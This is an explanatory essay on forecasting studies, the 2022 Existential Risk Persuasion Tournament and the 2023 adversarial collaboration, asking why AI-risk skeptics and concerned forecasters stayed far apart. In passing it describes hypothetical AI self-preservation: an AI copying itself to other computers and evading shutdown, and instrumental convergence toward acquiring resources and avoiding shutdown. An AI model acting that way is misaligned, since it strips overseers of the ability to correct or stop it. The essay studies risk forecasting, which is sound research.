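# Forecasting tournaments that made AI risk camps answer each other's arguments

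## The two camps and the idea that they disagree because they read different things

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting exercise held from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make and judge predictions, recruited 169 people for it. Some were specialists in dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. They forecast how likely each danger was to cause a catastrophe, or human extinction, by 2100, and the institute offered bonuses for persuasive arguments. The two groups disagreed widely about AI at the start and still did at the end. In the abstract of *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger et al. (2023) ask why months of argument and millions of words did not bring rational forecasters closer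 together, even though the tournament "incentivized" them to persuade each other.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, wrote that the design was hoped to combine specialists' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at predicting to produce good shared estimates. He suggested that this failed because many participants had probably never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and a couple of months of discussion, split among many other questions, was too little time to absorb them. On the other side, Peter McCluskey, who took part, found he had spent so long on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a staple topic, that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people regarded recent AI progress as hype. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote both men in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and they made lack of engagement one of four hypotheses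 in a second study, which the institute ran in April and May 2023.

For that study they recruited eleven people to each of two camps. Members of the skeptic group had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the 2022 tournament. Members of the concerned group were people the researchers expected to put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10 percent. At the outset, the median skeptic put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.1 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. The split was mostly between forecasters and experts, but two of the skeptics were domain experts, recruited by the institute for their knowledge of a field, and several of the concerned participants had strong public records on short-run questions. The skeptics did not think the matter was trivial, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is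 a high risk."

### What a forecast for 2100 means

In the 2023 study, an existential catastrophe means either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Nobody could confirm a forecast of such a catastrophe, because extinction would leave no one to check it and a collapse that began in 2099 would take another million years to qualify. If humanity survived to 2100, people could check the forecasts, but the result would not do much to settle who had the better estimate. The median skeptic's probability of survival (99.9 percent) was only about a third higher than the median concerned participant's (75 percent).

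The number is therefore a degree of belief, which is easiest to understand by comparison. A 25 percent estimate means the forecaster finds the catastrophe as likely as drawing a spade from a shuffled pack, while 0.1 percent is about as likely as ten heads in a row. People handle very low probabilities badly. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader pointed to a survey of the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee replied that, in their personal opinion, experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible to this effect.

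Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the question is still worth asking because people in congressional hearings and policy workshops on AI already assume the risk is big enough to matter. He said hardly any of them state the number they start from.

The practice of stating such numbers and then grading them comes from forecasting tournaments. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, developed these over several decades, first with political experts and later with large pools of volunteers. Competitors give probabilities for events that will soon either happen or not. The organizers then compute something like the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if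 it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 and a forecast of 20 percent scores 0.64. Competitors can expect their best score by stating what they believe. Superforecasters earned their name on short-range questions. In one comparison that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. They also cite work by Tetlock and others in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead still beat simple base rates on some kinds of question, though they were much less accurate than at two years.

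A few months before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed a substitute measure for questions that will not resolve for decades. Organizers split strong forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast, which gives an answer within days. The three called this a "silver-standard" measure, to be trusted only where it demonstrably reduced noise or bias, or helped to predict things that can be checked. How well a participant predicts other participants' forecasts is called intersubjective accuracy. A high score is some evidence that a person knows what the other side thinks, though it would not prove anyone right about 2100.

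### Selective exposure and three things that resemble it

Selective exposure means meeting mostly the arguments and evidence that favor one side, by choice or through one's surroundings. Two invented readers, Ruth and Colin, illustrate this. Ruth works among people who study AI safety, and she has mostly read the argument that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones, as it did for large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Colin came to forecasting through politics and economics, and he has mostly read about predicted upheavals that came slowly or never came. Neither need be biased. If exposure fully explains their disagreement, they would hold each other's views had they read each other's material.

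Ruth might also be *searching for confirming evidence*. She can do this even when her reading is perfectly balanced, for example by going through Colin's slow transitions looking for the exceptions. This habit often leads to selective exposure, because people who want support choose books that provide it, but giving her the other books would not stop her searching this way. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) lean towards this explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed version of the tournament report. They argue that failure to converge would be puzzling in methodical reasoners, but is less so in people who look for confirmation when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated other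 people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

This fits, but so do other explanations. Someone who sincerely believes the danger will arrive late would also give ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. And people with worried colleagues seem likely to overestimate how worried everyone else is, which is selective exposure again.

Colin might be *discounting the other side's sources*. He reads Ruth's file and follows the argument, but thinks that people with careers in AI risk would have written it whether or not the risk was real. An experimenter can detect this by keeping the content the same and changing the messenger. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment of this kind. Earlier work had found that evidence-based conversations with a chatbot lowered belief in conspiracy theories. The new experiment found that the effect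 persisted when people thought the chatbot was human, so the facts seem to explain much of it. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* hints that the messenger matters too. Debaters who thought their opponent was an AI had 37 percent higher odds of moving towards that opponent's view than those who thought it was a person. That is only a correlation, and agreeing with the opponent may have influenced debaters' guesses about who the opponent was.

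Ruth and Colin may also read everything, trust everyone, and still give the same evidence different weight. Ruth thinks the fate of the mammoths is informative about AI. Colin thinks it is nearly worthless because the mammoths did not build the humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the 2023 study, reports a similar difference between the real camps. The concerned were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting. Professional training does not prevent such differences. In slides for the American Society for Nutrition (2022), the psychologist Cory Clark cited six studies, the oldest from 1975, for the claim that scientists' prior beliefs and their theoretical and political leanings affect how they judge research, including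 their own.

### The arithmetic of changing one's mind

Bayesian updating is the standard account of how evidence ought to change a probability, and it makes the difference between these explanations easier to see. Turn a probability p into odds, p/(1−p). The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

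Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + ln(likelihood ratio)

Log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), are thus the scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up.

Suppose Ruth and Colin both start with a 2 percent probability of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 49. The evidence in Ruth's file has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of catastrophe, and the evidence in Colin's has a ratio of 1/10.

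| What they have read | Ruth | Colin | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Their own file only | 16.9% | 0.20% | 4.61 |
| Both files, with the same weights | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Both files, but each lets the other's file change the odds only by a factor of 1.5 | 12.0% | 0.31% | 3.79 |

With equal weights, swapping files eliminates the disagreement. In the last row, Ruth and Colin also swap files completely, but more than four fifths of the gap remains. Ruth's forecast falls by about five percentage points and Colin's rises by about a tenth of a point, though both move by exactly the same amount in log-odds (0.41).

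The factor of 1.5 could have two explanations. Colin may find the argument weak. Or he may think its authors would have written it with 90 percent probability if the danger were real and 60 percent if it were not, which also gives a factor of 1.5, however good the argument seems. We can't tell from final forecasts alone whether someone discounted the source or gave the argument itself a different weight. To find out, researchers have to ask people for their reasons or vary the source.

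On the same scale, the real camps of 2023 started 5.8 apart. Moving someone from the skeptics' median to the concerned camp's median would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 333, equivalent to between eight and nine independent pieces of evidence that each double the odds.

A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann makes lasting disagreement seem even stranger. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarizes it, rational Bayesian agents who start from identical priors, and who have common knowledge of one another's rationality and current probabilities, must hold the same probability. Under those conditions, Ruth and Colin would not even need to swap files to agree. The same paper treats the assumption of identical priors as problematic, with reason, since Ruth and Colin both began at 2 percent only because the example assumed it.

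### What common exposure should do

The prediction being tested is that if the camps still disagree because they read different things, paying or requiring both to engage with the same arguments should reduce the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues make nearly the same prediction, that the groups should agree more than before once they have had enough high-quality engagement to understand each other's arguments. Either side could move, and the gap need not close entirely, since exposure may explain only part of it. Critics can still ask how much engagement is enough, and whether the camps already knew each other's arguments when they signed up.

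The 2022 tournament used team discussion to expose both camps to the same arguments. The 2023 study used adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which opponents state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their own. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) traces what seems to be the first explicit case to 1988, when researchers with conflicting results on goal setting designed experiments together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman independently arrived at a similar procedure and promoted it from 2001 as a replacement for the journal routine of critique, reply and rejoinder. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he called it "a good-faith effort to conduct debates by carrying out joint research". He did not expect it to convert opponents, and the journalist Mathew Ingram quotes him as saying, "People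 simply don’t change their minds about anything that matters."

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars in 13 adversarial collaborations and found that they rarely abandoned their original theory but often came away with a more nuanced view of the problem. All 29 came from projects that had been published or were close to it, so the sample probably makes the method look better than it is. Those scholars also had experiments they could argue about. McQueen and Müller think it is much harder to get a theorist to concede a point when no experiment can decide the matter, and a forecast for 2100 is close to that situation. The 2023 study tried to get around this by looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would be expected to change a person's forecast on the main question, usually ones that resolve by 2030.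 Even so, the method's history suggested that eight weeks of it would shift views only modestly, whatever the reason for the camps' disagreement.

Participants were volunteers paid by the institute, so their exposure to opposing arguments was "forced" roughly as a university course forces students to read. In 2023 the organizers asked the skeptics to read a series of essays on AI risk and put members of opposite camps on video calls where each had to summarize the other's views. It was harder to make participants pay attention, and they were free to leave. A commenter on the 2022 announcement gave the tournament's dropout rates as 19 percent for superforecasters and 51 percent for experts, and a participant recalled in the same discussion that most other people's notes took effort to read. Those who stayed had agreed to months of argument with strangers about existential risk, so they are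 presumably more willing than most people to hear an opponent out.

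## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

In spring 2022, Tetlock's research team advertised for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum. Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good, and many regard AI as one of the gravest dangers of the century. In the advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the team asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. The team offered them between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, and a training module that had made forecasters more accurate in a randomized trial.

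More than 500 people expressed interest. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third rater settled their disagreements. (These details come from the 2025 journal article as reported in *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison, labelled unverified, of that article with the 2023 working paper.) 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Rose Hadshar's write-up of the AI results, produced with the institute, swaps the two numbers, but this must be a slip, since the same write-up counts 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI.

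The experts and superforecasters did move in different circles. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quoted the working paper as finding that about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. This is a crude measure, because we can infer little about what people have read from their attendance at one meetup, and most of the experts had apparently never been to one. But selective exposure requires some difference of this kind, and the two groups had one from the start of the tournament.

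### Four stages, and when the two sides met

In the first stage, which began in June, participants gave their forecasts and wrote down their reasons without seeing anyone else's. In the second stage, they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. They could read their teammates' forecasts and rationales, argue about them in writing, and revise their own forecasts.

The organizers did not mix experts and superforecasters until the third stage, when participants could again revise their forecasts after reading and debating their new teammates' arguments. In the fourth stage, they also saw work from other teams before making their final forecasts, which they could update until October 31.

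The order of the stages affects what the tournament can tell us about selective exposure. If anything, the second stage increased it, since people spent weeks talking only to others with a similar background. The two groups began seeing the same arguments only in the third stage. One participant recalled, in the discussion under the announcement, that experts and superforecasters met only after months, when forum posts were no longer required. The tournament involved four months of debate, but the two sides debated each other for only part of that time. They also had little time for each question. Three hours a week for 16 weeks comes to 48 hours, which had to cover AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change along with dozens of shorter-run questions. Another participant remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics.

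Participants wrote more than five million words, and each team had to summarize the main arguments behind its members' differing forecasts. Hadshar's digest of these summaries includes arguments on both sides about AI. Teams that expected little danger argued that bigger models might not keep performing better, that people had a poor record of predicting advanced AI, and that millions of people live so remotely that an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them. Other teams, or other members of the same ones, replied that recent progress had come faster than forecasters predicted, that an AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, and that it might need to succeed only once. Participants also disagreed about whether people would give AI control over critical systems, with one side expecting people to see this as too risky and the other expecting it to be too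 efficient to resist.

A participant who read the summaries would thus have met the main arguments from both sides. Nobody checked whether participants had understood them.

### What the organizers paid for

The organizers could reward accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, such as how much money would be spent on computing power for the largest AI experiment by 2024. They also gave prizes for good rationales. These were meant to reward explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so that participants would not profit from persuading teammates of something false.

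To score forecasts for years after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting other participants' forecasts. Suppose two groups of careful people estimate the number of beans in a jar that will stay sealed until 2100. The organizer pays each member of the first group for predicting the second group's median estimate. Members of the first group can't see the second group's work, so their best approach is to measure the jar, work out how much space a bean takes up, and assume that the others are doing the same. If the second group's median is 3,100, someone who measured and predicted 2,900 has missed by 200, while someone who guessed 10,000 without measuring has missed by 6,900. The organizer can pay them without waiting until 2100, and has some reason to think that the first person knows more about the beans.

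The method fails if everyone makes the same mistake. If the jar has a false bottom and neither group notices, the money goes to people who missed it. The method also gets weaker when the groups have talked, because people can then remember what the others said instead of measuring.

For questions about the distant future, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Suppose Ruth and Colin are asked whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, on which the experts' median was 3 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. A simplified scoring rule adds up their misses in percentage points.

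| | Own forecast | Prediction for experts | Prediction for superforecasters | Total miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10% | 5% | 2% | 3.62 points |
| Colin | 0.1% | 4% | 0.5% | 1.12 points |

Colin does better. Neither his 0.1 percent nor Ruth's 10 percent enters the calculation.

A superforecaster who came to accept the experts' arguments about AI would have earned nothing extra from reciprocal scoring by raising her own forecast for 2100. She would have earned just as much by correctly predicting the experts' median of about 3 percent and leaving her own forecast unchanged. The organizers paid participants for persuading others and for knowing what others thought, but on the question where the two sides disagreed most, they had no way to pay anyone for being persuaded when they should have been. Participants may have updated honestly anyway, since most of them presumably cared about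 the subject. But accounts that call the tournament "incentivized" suggest more pressure to converge than there was.

### The forecasts

The AI questions used simpler definitions than the 2023 study did. A catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of humans die within five years. Extinction included any fall in the human population below 5,000. These are the medians that Hadshar reports:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
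|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the risk by 2100 was between five and six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. On these medians, the experts placed over a third of the extinction risk before 2050, compared with less than a tenth for the superforecasters.

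For all causes together, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. According to the institute's announcement, the groups were furthest apart in percentage points on AI and closest on nuclear war, so biological risk fell in between. A commenter gave the experts' median for nuclear extinction by 2100 as 0.55 percent and the superforecasters' as 0.074 percent, a gap of about half a percentage point, compared with 2.6 points for AI. In log-odds, however, the gaps are almost the same, at 2.0 for nuclear extinction and 2.1 for AI extinction.

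The disagreement about AI looks ordinary in log-odds but exceptional on the other scale. If log-odds are the better comparison, the strange literature on AI risk can't be the whole explanation, because nuclear specialists also put the probability of extinction from nuclear war about seven times as high as the superforecasters did. Selective exposure could still explain both gaps, since people who spend their careers on any danger read a great deal about it. But it would have to affect specialists in general, not just those in AI.

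Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Their reading could explain this too, since effective altruists discuss all of these dangers. Some people may also be more willing than others to assign a high probability to a disaster that has never happened.

The superforecasters' median estimates of biological risk, combining natural and engineered diseases, were 1.8 percent for catastrophe and 0.012 percent for extinction. The institute's funders worried that a debate about engineered diseases would spread dangerous information, so the organizers left that question out of the main tournament and asked it once, in a survey afterwards. Because forecasters had no chance to persuade each other about it, the biological estimates can't show whether debate works better on subjects other than AI.

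The superforecasters thought nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as AI catastrophe (4 percent against 2.13 percent), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. When asked how to spend $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second by the end of the tournament. People whose probability estimates differ eightfold can still agree on where extra money should go, particularly if they think a field is underfunded.

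### How far the forecasts moved

The institute had expected the two sides to converge. Avital Morris, writing with the institute about its plans after the tournament, says that on the most disputed questions, such as whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the gap was almost as wide at the end as at the start. In the journal version, Karger and colleagues report that neither side "materially moved the other's views". The working paper reports that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds between the first and last stages.

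The most active participants did not shift their views more than the rest, as they should have if the gap persisted because people hadn't taken in enough of the other side's arguments. This is evidence against the simple idea that more exposure means more agreement, but it is not very strong. Participants chose how active to be, and the people who write most in an argument are often those with the firmest opinions. They may also have written a lot without reading much of what the other side wrote.

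Only 111 people, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts, completed all four stages, according to the footnote from the journal article that *Deep Analysis* quotes. The AI medians are based on forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so at least 16 of them had not finished the tournament. Someone who left in the second stage could not be persuaded by anything in the third. Including the dropouts makes the medians more representative of everyone who signed up, but it also makes the forecasters seem less willing to change their minds than those who heard the whole argument.

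Hadshar gives separate medians for the 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts who answered the survey at the end. Their median tournament forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 were 0.225 percent and 2 percent, respectively, both lower than the medians for all participants. The gap between the two groups was 2.2 in log-odds, slightly more than the 2.1 for all participants, so dropouts probably don't explain why the gap at the end was so wide. They could still distort a comparison between stages, because leaving them out lowers the experts' median from 3 percent to 2 percent even if nobody changed their mind.

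The same survey asked how likely extinction would be if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, defined as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor entirely, or something equally transformative. The superforecasters' median rose to 1 percent and the experts' to 6 percent. The two groups were still far apart when they assumed the same technology would arrive by the same date, so different views about the pace of AI progress can explain only part of their disagreement, at least if participants took the assumption seriously. The survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament had, so small differences between the survey and tournament answers don't mean much.

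### The people who knew what others thought

Participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This held within both groups, and it was not a small effect among the AI experts. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group at reciprocal scoring with the group as a whole:

| Forecasts for 2100 | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
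| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

The superforecasters' advantage at reciprocal scoring offers only uncertain support for the skeptics. Some evidence suggests that people who predict other forecasters well are also more accurate on short-range questions. If that holds for questions about 2100, the lower numbers deserve more weight. Hadshar calls this plausible but stresses that nobody knows whether it does hold. The superforecasters' advantage also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have done well because they knew each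 other. On questions that have since resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall.

Another result in the table seems to support selective exposure. Among the participants who best predicted other people's views, the experts' estimate of AI catastrophe is less than twice the superforecasters', whereas in the full groups it is more than five times as high. Perhaps people who understand both sides well end up with closer estimates.

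These numbers are weak evidence, because the median of five people is one person's answer and a single different expert could have changed the result considerably. The good predictors could also have agreed with each other more than the rest did without anyone having learned anything from anyone else. When people guess what others think, they tend to start from their own views. An expert who put AI extinction at 30 percent would then probably guess too high for both groups and miss the top fifth of predictors, even if she had read the skeptics' arguments closely. An expert at 1 percent would need much less insight to do well. Selecting the good predictors would then mean selecting people whose own views were already near the medians, and therefore close to each other. The journal article's finding that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts fits this explanation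 well.

One could separate the two explanations by looking at the order of events. If understanding the other side brings people together, participants should first get better at predicting the other group and then move towards it. Participants who were near the medians all along should score well from the first stage and move little.

### What the evaluators criticized

In the summer of 2024, The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research outside the usual journal process, released two anonymous reviews of the working paper, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2*. *Deep Analysis* lists their main criticisms, but because it is AI-generated and unverified, the list is more reliable as a guide to the topics than as a record of what the reviewers wrote.

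The reviewers' statistical criticisms were reportedly that the confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, that the paper lacked formal statistical inference, and that its way of combining forecasts was unsuitable. An example of the first problem is the superforecasters' 95 percent interval for total extinction risk by 2100. A commenter on the announcement had noticed that its upper end was only about twice its lower end, which seems absurdly confident for such a question. Another commenter explained that the interval describes where the *median superforecaster's answer* lies, so it would be narrow if 88 people all wrote 1 percent while privately having no idea. Reading it as the range in which the true risk probably lies is a natural mistake.

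The reviewers also questioned the tournament's design. They asked whether the questions were well framed, whether the organizers had chosen the right people as experts, and whether the paper had dealt adequately with bias from dropouts. They complained of a lack of training even though the advertisement mentioned a training module, so they may have meant training in handling very small probabilities. They also worried that participants had anchored on the "prior forecasts" the organizers displayed, adjusting too little from those numbers. This could well have distorted the level of the estimates, but it explains the gap between the groups less well, because if both had anchored on the same number, their estimates would have moved closer together.

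According to The Unjournal's summary, as cited in *Deep Analysis*, the researchers had not replied in writing. However, the journal version addresses some of the points. It includes a formal data statement and a replication package, but it has no new statistical tests and discusses dropouts more briefly than the working paper did. The journal's own referees may have prompted the changes, since the article appeared soon after the evaluations.

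The most substantial addition is a comparison with the Delphi method, an older procedure in which experts give estimates anonymously, see a controlled summary of what the others said, and revise over several rounds. The tournament borrowed from it but did not guarantee anonymity after the first stage, which Karger and colleagues now write "may have been a mistake". People find it easier to change their minds when they haven't publicly committed to a view and can do so without looking weak or confused. The researchers suggest keeping judgments anonymous through all four stages next time.

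It is hard to know how much this would have helped. One participant recalled a team of about a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames" with whom they formed no real connection. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn. A third had wanted calls to discuss the disagreements, because they could not remember ever changing a belief through a slow exchange of written comments. More anonymity might have suited the second participant and made things worse for the other two. The institute chose closer contact. Morris writes that it wanted to make sure the failure to converge was not due to "fluky method-specific factors", so it began developing exercises in which each side would have to show that it understood the other's arguments before rebutting them.

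## The adversarial collaboration of 2023

Several people who took part in the 2022 tournament, or read about it, thought the two sides had not properly heard each other out, and Rosenberg and colleagues quote three of them. Scott Alexander complained of too little time and suspected that even the "AI experts" might not have met the arguments before, since for all he knew they made robot arms. Peter McCluskey doubted the experts' knowledge, as he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought the organizers had chosen people for having some respectable publication on a catastrophic risk, and he expected such experts to beat random guessing, "but maybe not by a large margin". Damien Laird, another participant, wrote that teams posted fewer comments and chat messages as the tournament went on.

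If Alexander was right, superforecasters should become more worried about AI after spending weeks on only that subject. If McCluskey was right, they should shift their views after meeting people who know the subject well. If the problem was limited contact between the two sides, as Laird's account suggests, closer contact should narrow their disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues write that they designed their 2023 study partly to assess criticisms like these. Laird published his account in March 2023, a month before the study began, but Alexander and McCluskey published theirs in July, about seven weeks after it ended. So the researchers presumably anticipated these objections or heard them from someone else.

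### Who took part

The researchers picked eleven tournament participants who had given low forecasts of AI risk and had impressed the organizers or other participants with their written reasoning and collaborative manner. Nine were superforecasters. The other two were from the tournament's expert pool, which ranged from AI researchers at leading laboratories to graduate students in synthetic biology, so they weren't necessarily specialists in machine learning.

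To recruit the concerned group, the researchers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk and paid for this study. They then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, including people at the research organizations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. They wanted people who could explain the case for concern clearly.

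The study's funder helped to choose the concerned side, which made McCluskey's complaint much harder to repeat, because people who took the danger seriously had recommended or approved their own advocates. The skeptics had no similar say. The researchers recruited them from the tournament and did not seek out other skeptics, such as machine-learning engineers who thought the danger overblown. Some of the skeptics were frank about their technical limits. On a question about the price of computing power, one of them wrote, "I’m operating completely outside of my area of expertise here." A concerned participant could therefore spend eight weeks arguing with able skeptics and still not hear the best technical case against worrying.

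The recruitment did not produce two cleanly separated camps. At the start, the concerned participants' forecasts of an existential catastrophe ranged from 4 to 65 percent, so at least one was well below the 10 percent the researchers had expected. The skeptics' forecasts went up to 3 percent. One skeptic, under the alias Eve, has that figure in a worked example in the Forecasting Research Institute's anonymized replication files. The change of question may partly explain why a skeptic's forecast exceeded the 1 percent limit for that group, because the limit applied to extinction alone and the 2023 question also counted an unrecoverable collapse.

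### Eight weeks of reading, forecasting and calls

The study ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. The researchers asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten.

The organizers gave the skeptics essays to read beforehand, *Most Important Century* by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and the organization's staff recommended other material on AI risk. Most of the skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, and ARIA, a British government research agency. Only the skeptics had this extra preparation, which makes sense as an answer to Alexander but does less to address the opposite worry, that people who work on AI risk rarely talk to intelligent skeptics.

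Most of the debate took place in writing, on a forum the researchers set up. Moderators looked for the main disagreements, started threads about them, and stepped in a few times when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp. The pair summarized each other's views, then tried to come up with cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 hour-long calls, and a few more had no moderator.

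This was close to what Laird had wanted in 2022. His biggest open question after the tournament was how much better the results could have been with "a richer collaboration environment".

The richer part of the collaboration, direct conversation between opponents, was fairly small. Eleven pairs talking every two weeks for eight weeks would make 44 calls, so the typical participant probably had three or four, totaling three or four hours.

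Participants spent much of the remaining time looking for cruxes. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks, the researchers turned roughly eleven of the best into forecasting questions and asked everyone for quick answers, recommending about ten minutes on each. Four of the most promising got about an hour each. At the recommended pace, the forecasting would take nine or ten hours in total.

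Arguing about cruxes can show where a disagreement lies, though it is not quite the same as arguing about whether AI is dangerous. Suppose Colin, the skeptical reader from earlier, says he would stay at 0.1 percent even if an AI copied itself onto other computers and avoided being shut down. Ruth now knows that more evidence about AI's ability to escape won't change his estimate. His doubts must be about what would happen after an escape, perhaps whether the AI would want to kill everyone or be able to.

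The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, the most the researchers would pay for. The median concerned participant spent 31, or about four hours a week. Individual totals ranged from 25 to 100 hours, and some participants worked unpaid beyond the limit. The 2022 tournament asked for about 48 hours across all its subjects, so the skeptics' 80 hours on AI alone address much of Alexander's complaint about time. The concerned group had much less exposure to skeptical arguments.

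The skeptics' extra reading explains some of this difference, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and on writing out their reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that the skeptics were more likely to meet deadlines and more communicative by email, and wonders whether they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might score higher on openness to experience. Recruitment could explain much of this even if worried and unworried people don't differ in personality. The researchers picked the skeptics from a long tournament, partly for the quality of their written work, and found the concerned participants largely through recommendations. AI safety researchers may also have been busy in the spring of 2023.

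### Whether each side could state the other's case

At the end of the project, the researchers asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared the arguments each camp gave for its own side with those its opponents gave for that side. The participants' names here are aliases, A to K for skeptics and P to Z for the concerned.

| Argument | In the words of a supporter | In the words of an opponent |
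|---|---|---|
| Killing everyone is hard | James: "Extinction or near-extinction is really hard" | Pascal: "Killing everyone is really hard" |
| The case for danger is mostly theoretical | Gus: "risk assessments based on thought experiments not evidence" | Stella: "long lines of reasoning over several steps without any direct empirical evidence" |
| AI developers have reasons to be careless | Riley: "strong economic/political/academic incentives to move forward" | Ash: "There will be incentives to push away from caution during AI development" |

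Both camps also named the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people actually want) and instrumental convergence as leading reasons for concern. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. One skeptic, Blake, wrote the concerned side's entries in character and accused the skeptics of "smug dismissiveness".

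Writing for the skeptics, Blake complained that the concerned group "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". So at least one skeptic finished the collaboration thinking that selective exposure did explain the disagreement, and that it was the concerned group's problem.

The lists differ in places. The concerned group's own list opens with the argument that humanity would need many things to go right to survive. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the skeptics had left this argument out of their version. It may not have been popular, since Rosenberg and colleagues quote only Yael making it. But it directly answers the skeptics' repeated claim that extinction would need many things to go wrong.

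Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose one person thinks an AI catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn, each with a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3 percent. Suppose another person thinks *survival* requires five things, each with an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of survival is then about 33 percent, and the probability of catastrophe is about 67 percent, even though the second person is fairly optimistic about each step. The two people disagree about which outcome happens by default. A skeptic who missed this reply would have missed a rather important part of the case for concern.

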